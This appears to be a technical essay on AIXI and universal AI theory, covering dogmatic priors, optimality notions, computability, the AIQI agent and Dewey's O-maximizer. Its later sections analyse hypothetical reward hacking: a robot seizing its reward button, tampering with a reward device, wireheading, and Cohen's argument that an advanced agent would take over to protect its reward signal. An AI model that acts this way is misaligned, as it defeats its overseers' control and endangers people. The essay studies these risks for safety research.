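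$$\tfrac{8}{11} \times 4.7 + \tfrac{3}{11} \times 10 = 6.15$$

So AIXI explores, although it expects less reward from the trial than from the safe action. An agent that had to fix all ten actions in advance would play safe, because each risky action in a fixed sequence is worth only 0.418. The gain of 1.15 comes entirely from being able to react to the first result. The trial is already worthwhile with two cycles, where exploring is worth 1.05 and playing safe is worth 1.

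Many practical learning algorithms add a novelty bonus so that the agent tries new things, but AIXI's rule has no such term. Genewein and colleagues describe its exploration as implicit, meaning that the agent seeks information when it expects this to increase its reward and stops once it is sufficiently certain. A simple novelty-seeking agent would keep observing a source of random noise forever, but AIXI has no reason to observe it unless doing so brings reward.

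### A short program that ends exploration

If we add a fourth program that is 1 bit long, the four programs have weights 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64, which become 32/43, 8/43, 2/43 and 1/43 after rescaling. In the fourth program's environment, the safe action also gives a reward of 0.5, but taking the risky action even once means zero reward forever.

| Plan for ten cycles | Three programs | With the 1-bit program |
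|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5 | 5 |
| Always risky | 4.18 | 1.07 |
| Risky once, then whichever action is better | 6.15 | 1.57 |

AIXI now plays safe from the start, and a longer lifetime doesn't change this. Over many cycles, trying the risky action first gives an expected reward of about 0.16 per cycle, against 0.5 for playing safe. All four programs predict the same reward for the safe action, so the agent's experience never changes their weights. If the 5-bit program is the true one, AIXI gets half the reward it could have had in every cycle, even though all its predictions about the actions it takes are correct. The fourth program would still stop AIXI from exploring if it were 4 bits long, but not if it were 5.

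The same mechanism can be used to make AIXI follow almost any policy. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the construction a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, and scale values so that they lie between 0 and 1. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it pays 0 forever. The new prior is

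$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture because every environment in the class keeps a positive weight. The two components make identical predictions while the agent follows $\pi$, so their relative weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from $\pi$ yields nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ is therefore the only optimal choice whenever its expected value exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than one percent of the maximum value from doing so.

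This can make AIXI perform worse than chance. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about $\pi$ also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. If it chooses among slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep it at any machine that pays something. In the prediction task, only an agent with a horizon of one cycle avoids this problem, because the prospect of losing later rewards has no effect on it.

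The invariance theorem does not prevent this, even though its constant can be small. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine needs only about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits to run programs written for the original one, or about 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In passive prediction, this would raise the bound on total loss by 7 bits. But the same change can determine an agent's actions for the rest of its life, because the belief that keeps it following $\pi$ concerns actions it never takes. A single forced departure from $\pi$, followed by any reward above zero, would refute $\nu$.

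Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which AIXI has no preference between any two actions. For a lifetime of $m$ cycles with two actions, each program on their machine begins with $m$ arbitrary bits, which specify in which cycles to swap the two actions before the rest of the program reads them. Averaged over all strings of $m$ bits, every sequence of actions is equally likely to reach the rest of the program, whatever the agent does. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. This example is more artificial than the dogmatic one, because the machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and the result fails if the agent lives longer than $m$ cycles.

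### Optimality relative to a machine

These examples matter because Hutter claimed more for AIXI than good behavior under a favorable prior. He based this partly on the result that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

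For each policy $\pi$ and each rival that seems to improve on it, the proof constructs an environment in which $\pi$ does better. It starts from a history at which the two policies first choose different actions. Some program reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The program has to store only a finite history and one action, so it exists even if $\pi$ is not computable. An agent that always presses the same button is therefore Pareto optimal too, and Pareto optimality can't support the claim that AIXI is intelligent.

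A second measure does distinguish between policies. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score is a policy's value in each environment, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi$$

AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined to maximize that score. Computable policies can come arbitrarily close. If the agent discounts future rewards, a policy can store what AIXI would do in the first thousand or million cycles and do anything afterwards.

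But the weights $w_\nu$ depend on the reference machine, and AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if the test uses the same machine as the agent. Leike and Hutter define an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one a given AIXI chooses, and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. A universal prior can give this environment a weight of 0.999. On the resulting test, that AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. A dogmatic prior can instead make simple policies score high. On some machine, an agent that does nothing comes within 0.001 of the maximum score. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as the upper bound on this measure of intelligence, which is correct for each machine separately but doesn't define one ranking of agents that holds for all machines.

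### Performance in the long run

A third standard avoids the prior by measuring how well the agent does in the true environment after it has had time to learn. The agent's shortfall is the difference between the value of its policy from now on and that of the best policy from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if only its average over time does. An agent can explore forever and still meet the weaker standard, as long as it explores less and less often.

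Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weaker standard in all computable environments. In 2010, Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, even in deterministic environments, as Sunehag and Hutter recount in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012). Lattimore and Hutter show in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that no deterministic agent meets the stronger standard for any reasonable discount function. For some discount functions, including the geometric discount $\gamma^t$, some agents meet the weaker standard, but none of them is computable.

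A simple example shows why AIXI cannot meet the stronger standard. Let the safe action give a reward of 0.5 and the risky action 0. With a geometric discount, the agent loses a fixed amount of value each time it takes the risky action, so a strongly optimal agent can take it only finitely often. Let $T$ be the last cycle in which it does. A second environment is the same except that the risky action gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after $T$. A deterministic agent receives the same percepts in both environments, so it never takes the risky action after $T$ and receives 0.5 less than the optimal reward in every later cycle. This holds for any prior, so AIXI fails to be strongly optimal whichever reference machine is chosen.

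An agent can avoid this problem by exploring at random, because it then has no last trial that an environment could be built around. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced such an agent, called Inq. It goes on "expeditions", sequences of actions chosen to change its beliefs as much as possible in expectation, and meets the stronger standard (Catt, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). In experiments in small grid worlds, Inq outperformed other agents with long-run guarantees. One of these is BayesExp, which adds exploration to AIXI and meets the weaker standard on every reference machine. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agents explore by acting as if the most favorable environment still consistent with the evidence were the true one. In the example above, they would take the risky action immediately,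 however much weight the 1-bit program had.

But if the 1-bit program is the true one, the optimist gets no reward for the rest of its life, while AIXI collects 0.5 per cycle. This loss doesn't count against the optimist under asymptotic optimality. *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that every policy is optimal once the agent has fallen into a trap, because no other policy would do better. In uncertain environments with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into a trap. Leike and Hutter raise the same objection to BayesExp, which has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to lose it a great deal of reward. Catt's thesis includes a proof that any asymptotically optimal agent is eventually incapacitated.

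Catt's alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a human mentor who knows the environment well enough to avoid the traps. Mentee asks for help less and less and eventually outperforms the mentor. In a grid world with traps, it also did better than the asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee is weaker and depends on having a competent mentor, but it seems closer to what a designer would want. AIXI's refusal to explore can be a serious mistake or the only sensible policy, and the agent can't find out which without risking exploration.

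### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter had anticipated part of this criticism with a pair of environments. In one, an agent whose first action is 1 gets a reward of 1 forever, and an agent whose first action is 0 gets a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in will therefore get a reward of 0 forever in one of them, whichever action it chooses. So no universal agent can have a bound on lost reward that depends only on the complexity of the true environment, as the bound on prediction errors does.

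Hutter instead proved a relative result. If a single policy eventually earns nearly the best possible average reward in every environment in a class, then so does the Bayesian agent whose prior covers that class. Such classes include slot-machine problems, repeated games and ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always recover from its earlier actions. Hutter argues that failing at a task no policy can solve is not a flaw in AIXI. This is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI itself, because the class of all computable environments contains traps, so no single policy succeeds in all of them.

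AIXI is Bayes-optimal without restriction, meaning that no policy has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Hutter compares it to the standard solution for slot machines with unknown payout rates, which starts from a uniform prior over the rates and maximizes expected reward. Statisticians widely accept that solution as optimal, although it too depends on the prior.

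A dogmatic AIXI is also Bayes optimal with respect to its own prior, so the comparison is fair only up to a point. Bayes optimality guarantees that an agent makes the best use of its beliefs, but if the agent can't safely test them all, its performance depends heavily on its prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although it may still serve as a gold standard.

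One way to answer them would be to find a natural reference machine. In 2010 Markus Müller considered how likely each universal machine is to simulate each other one when fed random bits. He looked for a stable distribution over machines that would result from repeating this process, but no such distribution exists. Another proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a simple reference machine can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter object that someone must still choose the reference machine. Their own calculation also suggests that a dogmatic machine could pass this test, since it needs only a few bits to simulate the original, and the interpreter in the other direction can be fairly short if the dogma is a simple policy.

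As a more practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from the sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor on it. In the example, a record of someone else taking the risky action once would help more than any amount of further experience with the safe one. This approach requires choosing which data to include instead of searching for a neutral machine, so it gives up the claim that AIXI assumes nothing about the world beyond computability.

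### How far AIXI is from being computable

No program can compute AIXI's policy, whichever reference machine defines it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program did compute the policy. An environment could then run that program to predict AIXI's actions, and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes them and 1 in every cycle after its first deviation. This environment would be computable, so AIXI's prior would give it some positive weight $w$. In this environment, AIXI would receive only zeros and learn to expect them, until the value of its policy fell below $w$. But deviating would be worth at least $w$, because the environment is consistent with everything AIXI has observed, so its weight can't have fallen. AIXI would therefore deviate, contradicting the assumption that the program computes its policy.

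Some uncomputable functions can still be approximated. A function is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of answers that converges to the right one, even if the program never indicates how close it is. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise the theory could not guide practical work. AIXI, under Hutter's original definition and with an infinite horizon, is not limit computable on at least some reference machines.

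Leike and Hutter identify two obstacles to making AIXI limit computable. The first is ties. Better and better estimates of two actions' values eventually show which is higher, unless the values are exactly equal, in which case the order of the estimates may keep changing forever. An agent that accepts any action within some $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this problem. The second obstacle is that the original infinite-horizon definition counts only the rewards in futures where the environment never stops producing percepts, and a program can't confirm in finite time that an environment will continue forever. Leike and Hutter therefore count every reward the agent receives, including those before an environment ends. With both changes, AIXI becomes limit computable. An agent that always takes the exact best action is still harder to compute, but under the revised definition a program could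 do it with an oracle for the halting problem of machines that themselves have a halting oracle. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* also gives a limit-computable version of BayesExp, so adding exploration doesn't have to make an agent harder to approximate.

### What approximations have achieved

Limit computability is a very weak guarantee, and a practical agent has to act by a deadline. Hutter's AIXI*tl* considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle, and he proves it superior, in a formal sense, to every other agent within the same limits. Its computation time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 100 bits, shorter than many single lines of code, the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$.

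Joel Veness and colleagues made the best-known attempt at a usable approximation of AIXI in 2011. Their agent replaces the sum over all programs with a mixture of much simpler models, which predict each percept from the most recent part of the history, and it estimates the value of actions by sampling possible futures instead of listing them all. It learned to play tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a small, partially hidden version of Pac-Man from experience, without being told the rules. This showed that one general method can learn several different games, but the method has not scaled to anything like the tasks current AI systems handle. Genewein and colleagues say that approximations of AIXI are still impractical and acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

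### An agent without a model of the world

Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning that the agent learns which actions lead to high reward without predicting what else will happen. Until recently, every agent with a proof of optimality in general environments was model-based, like AIXI. Kim and Lee's AIQI is the first exception. Its hypotheses are predictions of its own return, which is the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ cycles if it takes a given action now and then continues as usual.

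In each cycle AIQI calculates the expected return of every action from a Bayesian mixture of such predictors, without planning or simulating the future. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest expected return, and otherwise it chooses at random. The agent learns the return of an action only $H$ cycles later, so the latest returns are never available as evidence. Kim and Lee solve this by inserting returns into the history only once every $N$ cycles, where $N$ is at least $H$, and by keeping $N$ separate predictors, one for each position in the period.

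The main theorem is that AIQI's shortfall eventually stays within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem's conditions allow $H = 66$ and $N = 104$, returns rounded to one of 1,000 levels, and one random choice per thousand cycles. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. The proof relies on the random choices. They always give every action some chance of being taken, so the agent's predictions, which are accurate along the path it takes, also become accurate for short departures from that path. Once no single departure would improve the return much, the total gain from a better policy is also small.

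In the example with the 1-bit program, AIQI would eventually try the risky action, learn its true return, and change its behavior if that return was high. But it would also try the risky action in the trap environment. With two actions and one random choice per thousand cycles, it would take about 2,000 cycles on average to fall into the trap, if it didn't do so earlier by mistake. So AIQI has the same weakness as the other asymptotically optimal agents.

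The theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture includes the correct predictor of AIQI's returns. Those returns depend on what AIQI will do, which depends on the mixture, so the condition is circular. AIXI avoids this circularity because its hypotheses concern only the environment, but as a result it has no model of itself. Kim and Lee meet the condition with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, it answers at random. The hypotheses in the mixture are then all the predictors that a program with this oracle can estimate. This shows that the condition is consistent, but it doesn't supply a mixture that an ordinary computer could run.

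AIQI also learns less than AIXI from other agents' experience. If the history comes from a different policy, AIQI learns what its actions would be worth if that policy continued afterwards. Suppose a bad driver always crashes after turning left. From the driver's record, AIQI would learn that turning left leads to a crash, while a model-based agent could work out that turning left is fine if it then steers properly. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even in classes of environments where AIXI would succeed.

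Kim and Lee's methods also repair an earlier result about Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts both its environment and its own future actions, and uses these predictions instead of planning. The original proof that Self-AIXI is optimal needed assumptions that the agent might not satisfy. Adding occasional random actions removes the need for those assumptions, but the grain of truth is still necessary.

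Genewein and colleagues see a possible connection between these two agents and large language models. If prediction can replace most of planning, then training a large model to predict varied data may approximate the most important part of a universal agent, with explicit search and planning added on top. They consider the argument incomplete and inconclusive, and note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. The theorems about AIQI assume a perfect Bayesian learner with a broad prior, so they don't establish how closely a trained network approximates one.

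## Replacing reward with a utility function: the O-maximizer

AIXI's designers can give it a job only by arranging for the environment to send high rewards when the job goes well, perhaps through a person with a button or a program that scores chess games. AIXI's formula includes the rewards but not this arrangement, so doing the job has value for the agent only to the extent that it raises expected reward.

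### Dewey's argument against reward

Dewey argues that reinforcement learning, applied in the real world, can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. People want other things, such as clean rooms or cures for diseases. Designers can arrange for the agent to receive reward when it achieves these things, but maximizing reward serves people's goals only while that arrangement holds, and a capable agent may find that it can get more reward by breaking it.

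Suppose a robot cleans rooms, and its owner presses a button that sends a reward of 1 after each cycle in which the room is clean. The robot succeeds in 60 percent of cycles, so its expected reward over the next 1,000 cycles is 600. It could also try to take control of the button. If the attempt works, the robot gets 1,000, but if it fails, the owner switches the robot off and it gets nothing. With a probability of success $p$, the attempt has an expected reward of $1{,}000p$, so a reward maximizer keeps cleaning when $p$ is below 0.6 and tries to take control of the button when $p$ is above 0.6.

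A robot with $p = 0.1$ cleans reliably, but we can't tell from its record what the same formula would make it do with $p = 0.9$. This is why Dewey worries about very capable agents in particular. The draft made the case in an appendix titled "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly". Curt Welch, who otherwise criticized the draft harshly in the thread Tyler started, agreed with that part.

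The owner could weaken the temptation by pressing the button more often. If the robot received 990 out of 1,000 rewards, it would give in only if $p$ were above 0.99. But an owner who rewards nearly every cycle gives the robot little reason to clean. Some researchers at the 2011 conference told Dewey that their systems had several reward signals, such as hunger, boredom and loneliness. Having several signals doesn't help if the agent maximizes some combination of them, because it can gain by controlling whatever produces them.

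The usual name for this behavior is wireheading. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the word to laboratory rats that went without food so that they could keep stimulating their own brains through an implanted wire. Dewey's argument soon influenced how other writers on AI risk described advanced systems. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reward maximizers aside because they may hijack their own reward, and assumes instead that a future AI will have a utility function over states of affairs. (Dewey's function applies to histories, which is a different thing if the agent's sensors can be wrong.)

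### An agent that has to find out where reward comes from

The robot in the example already knows what the button does. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. They find that the agent can never separate the reward message from what it refers to. People may send a large reward to indicate that they like the state of the world, but the agent may conclude that they like the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this. Hutter originally put reward into the framework so that people could dictate what is good, so the paper is partly a criticism of that plan.

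In the cleaning example, one hypothesis is that clean rooms produce reward, and another is that the button's signal does. Both predict every reward the robot has received so far, so its experience has not changed the ratio of their weights. AIXI considers both because, as Genewein and colleagues note, its hypotheses cover every computable reward function.

The two hypotheses disagree about what happens if the robot sends the signal itself and leaves the room dirty. Suppose that a failed trial costs the robot only the reward for one cycle, and a successful one lets it collect 1 in every cycle from then on. If the signal hypothesis has weight $w$ and $m$ cycles remain, the trial changes the expected total by

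$$w\,(0.4m + 0.6) - 0.6$$

With 1,000 cycles left, the trial is worthwhile if $w$ is above about 1/670, and with a million left, if $w$ is above about 1/670,000. Under AIXI's prior, the robot would skip the trial only if the signal hypothesis were more than 9 bits longer than its rival in the first case, and more than 19 bits longer in the second. With two cycles left, $w$ would have to exceed 0.43. If the owner switches the robot off after a failed trial, $w$ has to exceed 0.6 however long the robot's life, so what the robot stands to lose from the trial matters at least as much as the prior.

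Cohen and colleagues' argument rests on six assumptions. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen considers how each might fail.

| Assumption about an advanced agent | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | It collects high rewards without ever asking where they come from |
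| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Its designers make it very pessimistic, or keep it close to imitating people |
| It has no strong initial bias against the signal hypothesis | It has only ever seen a toy world, such as a chessboard |
| Testing the two hypotheses against each other is cheap | It cares only about the near future |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it can probably manage it, given enough possible actions | Its designers lock it in a box together with its human operator |
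| It can beat a weaker player at any game that can be won | No one ever builds an agent that capable |

The chess example shows how the bias can arise. The hypothesis that the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward is short to describe. The rival hypothesis has to describe the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell in that computer. But an agent that does useful work in the economy needs a model of the real world anyway, so adding the memory cell requires much less extra description.

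The last two assumptions explain why tampering would lead to disaster. Once the agent controls the signal, people are the main threat to that control, and stopping them from interfering for a whole lifetime takes power and resources. Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent for which all six assumptions hold would kill everyone. Cohen estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 39 percent or more, and sees only a 10 percent chance that every dangerous agent whose developers ignore the argument will happen to violate at least one assumption. These figures are personal judgments, which Cohen describes as deliberately optimistic. The assumptions are more useful than the overall estimate because a designer can try to build an agent that violates one of them.

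### Whether trained agents want reward

The most common objection is that a system trained with rewards does not necessarily pursue reward. Training strengthens whatever behavior led to reward, so the system may end up pursuing something that accompanied it, such as clean rooms. Critics compare such a system to a monk who knows that a drug would give him more pleasure than any meditation, but refuses it because it would change what he cares about.

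Cohen replies with the example of a system that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out what produces points in each game and then pursue that. Cohen argues that a system that has learned this strategy would try it in other settings and find that it works there too. As for people, Cohen says that evolution built in many of our desires directly, so we can't infer from our indifference to maximizing a reward signal in the brain what a pure reinforcement learner would pursue.

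The video games show that a capable system must be able to pursue reward when a task requires it, but not that reward becomes its final goal. The system could seek points as a means to something else, as a person playing for prize money does. The objection therefore somewhat weakens predictions about trained neural networks, but it doesn't weaken Dewey's claim about AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition. Wyeth and Hutter accept that claim, writing that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. They take this as a reason to study agents whose final goal is a component the designer can set.

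### The change of formula

Dewey's replacement changes one factor in the rule for choosing actions. In Dewey's setting, a reward maximizer picks

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\; P(h \mid h_{<k}\,a)$$

where $h$ runs over the complete histories of $m$ cycles that continue the agent's actual past. An O-maximizer picks

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} U(h)\; P(h \mid h_{<k}\,a)$$

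The agent still predicts whole histories from its past and the action it is considering, and still takes the action with the highest expected value. But the value of a history now comes from a function $U$ that the designer writes into the agent, so percepts no longer need to contain a reward.

Suppose the cleaning robot's percepts include a camera image, and $U$ counts the cycles in which the image shows a clean room. Let $p$ be 0.9, and suppose the robot cleans nothing while it is busy with the button.

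| Plan | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Clean for 1,000 cycles | 600 | 600 |
| Take control of the button | 900 | 0 |

The reward maximizer goes for the button and the O-maximizer cleans. It predicts the consequences of seizing the button just as accurately, but a history full of button presses and dirty rooms scores nothing. (It may still gain by holding a picture of a clean room in front of its camera.)

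AIXI's goal is the special case in which $U(h)$ is the sum of the rewards in $h$. Other choices of $U$ can express any goal that depends on the agent's actions and percepts. A designer can give a score of 1 for reaching a target once, score a day by its worst moment instead of its average, or subtract points for certain actions regardless of their consequences. Hibbard writes several agents from the literature in a similar form, but with a utility for each moment of the history instead of one for the whole. A reinforcement learner's utility is its latest reward. A prediction-seeking agent's utility is 1 whenever it has predicted the next percept correctly, and a knowledge-seeking agent's utility is higher for less probable histories.

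Dewey leaves $P$ unspecified, whereas AIXI uses the universal mixture $\xi$. This makes Dewey's definition more general, because any method of prediction can supply $P$, but none of the results about AIXI's learning carry over automatically. Leaving $P$ unspecified can also hide problems in the design, because much depends on $P$. For example, $P$ has to cover the agent's own later actions, since the sum runs over complete histories without the later maximizations in AIXI's rule. Wyeth and Hutter return to using the universal mixture.

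### Every agent is an O-maximizer

Dewey's draft contains a short proof that the new class of agents includes all agents. Take any agent whose actions follow a deterministic policy $\pi$, and define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_n = \pi(h_{<n}) \text{ for every cycle } n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an O-maximizer with this utility function has acted like $\pi$ up to cycle $k$. If it takes any action other than the one $\pi$ prescribes, every continuation has utility 0, so the action's expected utility is 0. If it takes $\pi$'s action, the expected utility is the probability that it will go on acting like $\pi$ to the end. If this probability is above 0 under $P$, the O-maximizer takes $\pi$'s action. The same reasoning applies in every later cycle. An agent that plans with AIXI's alternating maxima doesn't need the condition on $P$, since it assumes it will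 choose $\pi$'s actions later.

The construction fails if a hardware fault makes the agent depart from $\pi$ even once, because every continuation then has utility 0 and the agent no longer prefers any action to another. With alternating maxima, a designer can repair this by letting $U$ count the cycles in which the action matches $\pi$. A policy that tosses coins is harder to capture, because a utility function can permit random choices but can't make them strictly better than the alternatives. An O-maximizer would toss a coin between two actions only if both had the same expected utility, and then always taking the first would be just as good.

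So O-maximizers as a class have no characteristic behavior. Dewey remarked in the draft that it would have been convenient to find one, to contrast with the appendix on reward maximizers. One O-maximizer outputs zeros forever, another switches itself off at the first opportunity, and a third is AIXI, which seizes control of its reward button. Knowing that an agent is an O-maximizer is therefore not enough to tell whether it is safe or dangerous. That requires a restriction on $U$, for example that it doesn't depend on the agent's actions, or that it rises with the number of paperclips the agent sees.

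Whether reward maximizers differ in this respect depends on what the designer may choose. A critic of the draft pointed out that one could give a reward maximizer false memories from before it was built, in which a certain response to each possible situation always brought reward, and so train it to do almost anything for a limited time. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior has a similar effect without the memories, making AIXI follow nearly any computable policy because it expects to lose all reward if it deviates. Both methods work by giving the agent false beliefs. Dewey's contrast still holds for agents that predict accurately, since such a reward maximizer will take the button whenever doing so increases its expected reward, while an O-maximizer can do anything, depending on $U$.

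### Is the result trivial?

Dewey introduced the construction with the word "trivially", and the published chapter omits the construction. But in online arguments about whether people have utility functions, some readers treated it as a proof that they do. Opponents compared $U_\pi$ to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. To evaluate $U_\pi$, a machine has to run $\pi$, see which action it would take, and label that action with a 1. The label plays no part in the choice, because $\pi$ has already made it.

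A favorite example in the dispute is an agent with cyclic choices. In each cycle the environment offers two of three fruits. The agent takes the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherry, and the cherry over the apple. No utilities for the three fruits can produce this behavior, because the apple would need a higher utility than the banana, the banana a higher one than the cherry, and the cherry a higher one than the apple. But a history records the offer as well as the choice, so a utility function on histories can assign six separate numbers:

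| Offer | Choice with utility 1 | Choice with utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or banana | Apple | Banana |
| Banana or cherry | Banana | Cherry |
| Cherry or apple | Cherry | Apple |

Adding up these utilities over a lifetime makes the cyclic agent an O-maximizer, but $U$ now contains the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent holds a banana and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. It pays a cent to swap the banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. It ends up with a banana again and three cents less, yet its behavior is optimal under $U$. A utility function that rates whatever an agent does as optimal can't help anyone find the agent's errors.

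History dependence isn't always a trick of this kind. Someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may want jam next, and the other way round. No fixed ranking of sandwiches captures this sensible preference, but a utility function on histories expresses it directly.

The two sides were mostly answering different questions. The result is correct about what the framework can represent, and it refutes the claim that some behavior lies beyond utility maximization (random choices aside). But $U_\pi$ does not explain an agent's behavior. Program length gives a rough test of whether a utility function is explanatory. Describing an agent through $U_\pi$ takes a program for $\pi$ plus the labels and a planner, so the program for $\pi$ alone is a shorter description. For a player that wins every winnable chess position, however, the rules, a search procedure and a score of 1 for checkmate are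 vastly shorter than a list of its moves, so including the goal shortens the description.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar objection to defining goals by behavior. If the goal already specifies the policy, the agent only has to carry it out, and intelligence surely involves more computation than that. The paper instead starts from preferences over histories, without reference to any particular environment, and leaves the agent to work out how to bring about the preferred histories.

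### Hibbard's reduction and Dewey's reply

Soon after the draft appeared, Hibbard argued on a mailing list that Dewey had changed nothing. Give the agent a reward of 0 in every cycle but the last, and let the last reward be the utility of the whole history:

$$r_1 = \dots = r_{m-1} = 0, \qquad r_m = U(h)$$

The sum of the rewards is then $U(h)$, the two formulas agree for every action, and the O-maximizer is a reward maximizer with a single reward at the end. (The draft allowed utilities for outcomes that the agent infers from its history, so Hibbard's version of the last reward was an expected utility. When utility is defined on the history itself, that reward is simply $U(h)$.) If O-maximizers are reward maximizers, Dewey's argument that reward maximizers behave badly would apply to them too.

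Dewey replied that rewards in this framework are part of the percept and come from the environment, so a number that the designer defines by a formula is not a reward, even if it is called one. Hibbard's agent is therefore an O-maximizer, which is why it makes the same choices as one.

The disagreement matters in practice because turning Hibbard's definition into a real reward requires a device outside the agent that reads the history, computes $U(h)$ and sends the result. Suppose the robot expects a utility of 0.6 from doing its job. It could instead tamper with the device so that it sends a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 otherwise, but the resulting history would have a utility of 0.1. A reward maximizer would tamper, since that raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.8. An O-maximizer would do its job, because it judges tampering by the utility of the resulting history. Hibbard's equation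 holds only in histories where the device works, but the agent also predicts histories where it doesn't.

So Dewey is right that the argument against reward doesn't transfer by way of Hibbard's equation. Welch thought it transfers for a different reason, which is that any real O-maximizer needs hardware to calculate $U$, and a clever enough agent could modify that hardware too. Dewey replied that the agent judges such a modification by its present $U$, which normally gives it no reason to make the change. In the later paper, Hibbard accepts that human-designed reinforcement learners would pursue reward at the expense of their designers' goals. He also treats reward as a special kind of utility function on histories, which reverses the mailing-list argument by making reward maximizers a subset of utility maximizers.

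### Which goals a sum of rewards can express

Even if reward is dangerous as a signal, it might still be able to describe every goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a number the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what this requires. They represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, or gambles for short, and begin with the four classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

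- Completeness: for any two gambles, the goal prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a gamble at least as good as a second, which is at least as good as a third, is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if one gamble lies between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

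A preference satisfies these axioms if and only if it ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function $u$ on histories. That is the kind of goal an O-maximizer can have. Turning such a goal into rewards is then easy. The reward for each new step $t$ after a history $h$ is the change in utility it brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

If the utility of a growing history goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.7, the rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.7. The agent receives these rewards as it acts, whereas Hibbard's single reward comes at the end. *What is ambitious value learning?* likewise notes that a designer's choice between utility and reward functions makes no material difference if both may depend on history. AIXI's rewards can depend on history because its environments can compute them from everything that has happened.

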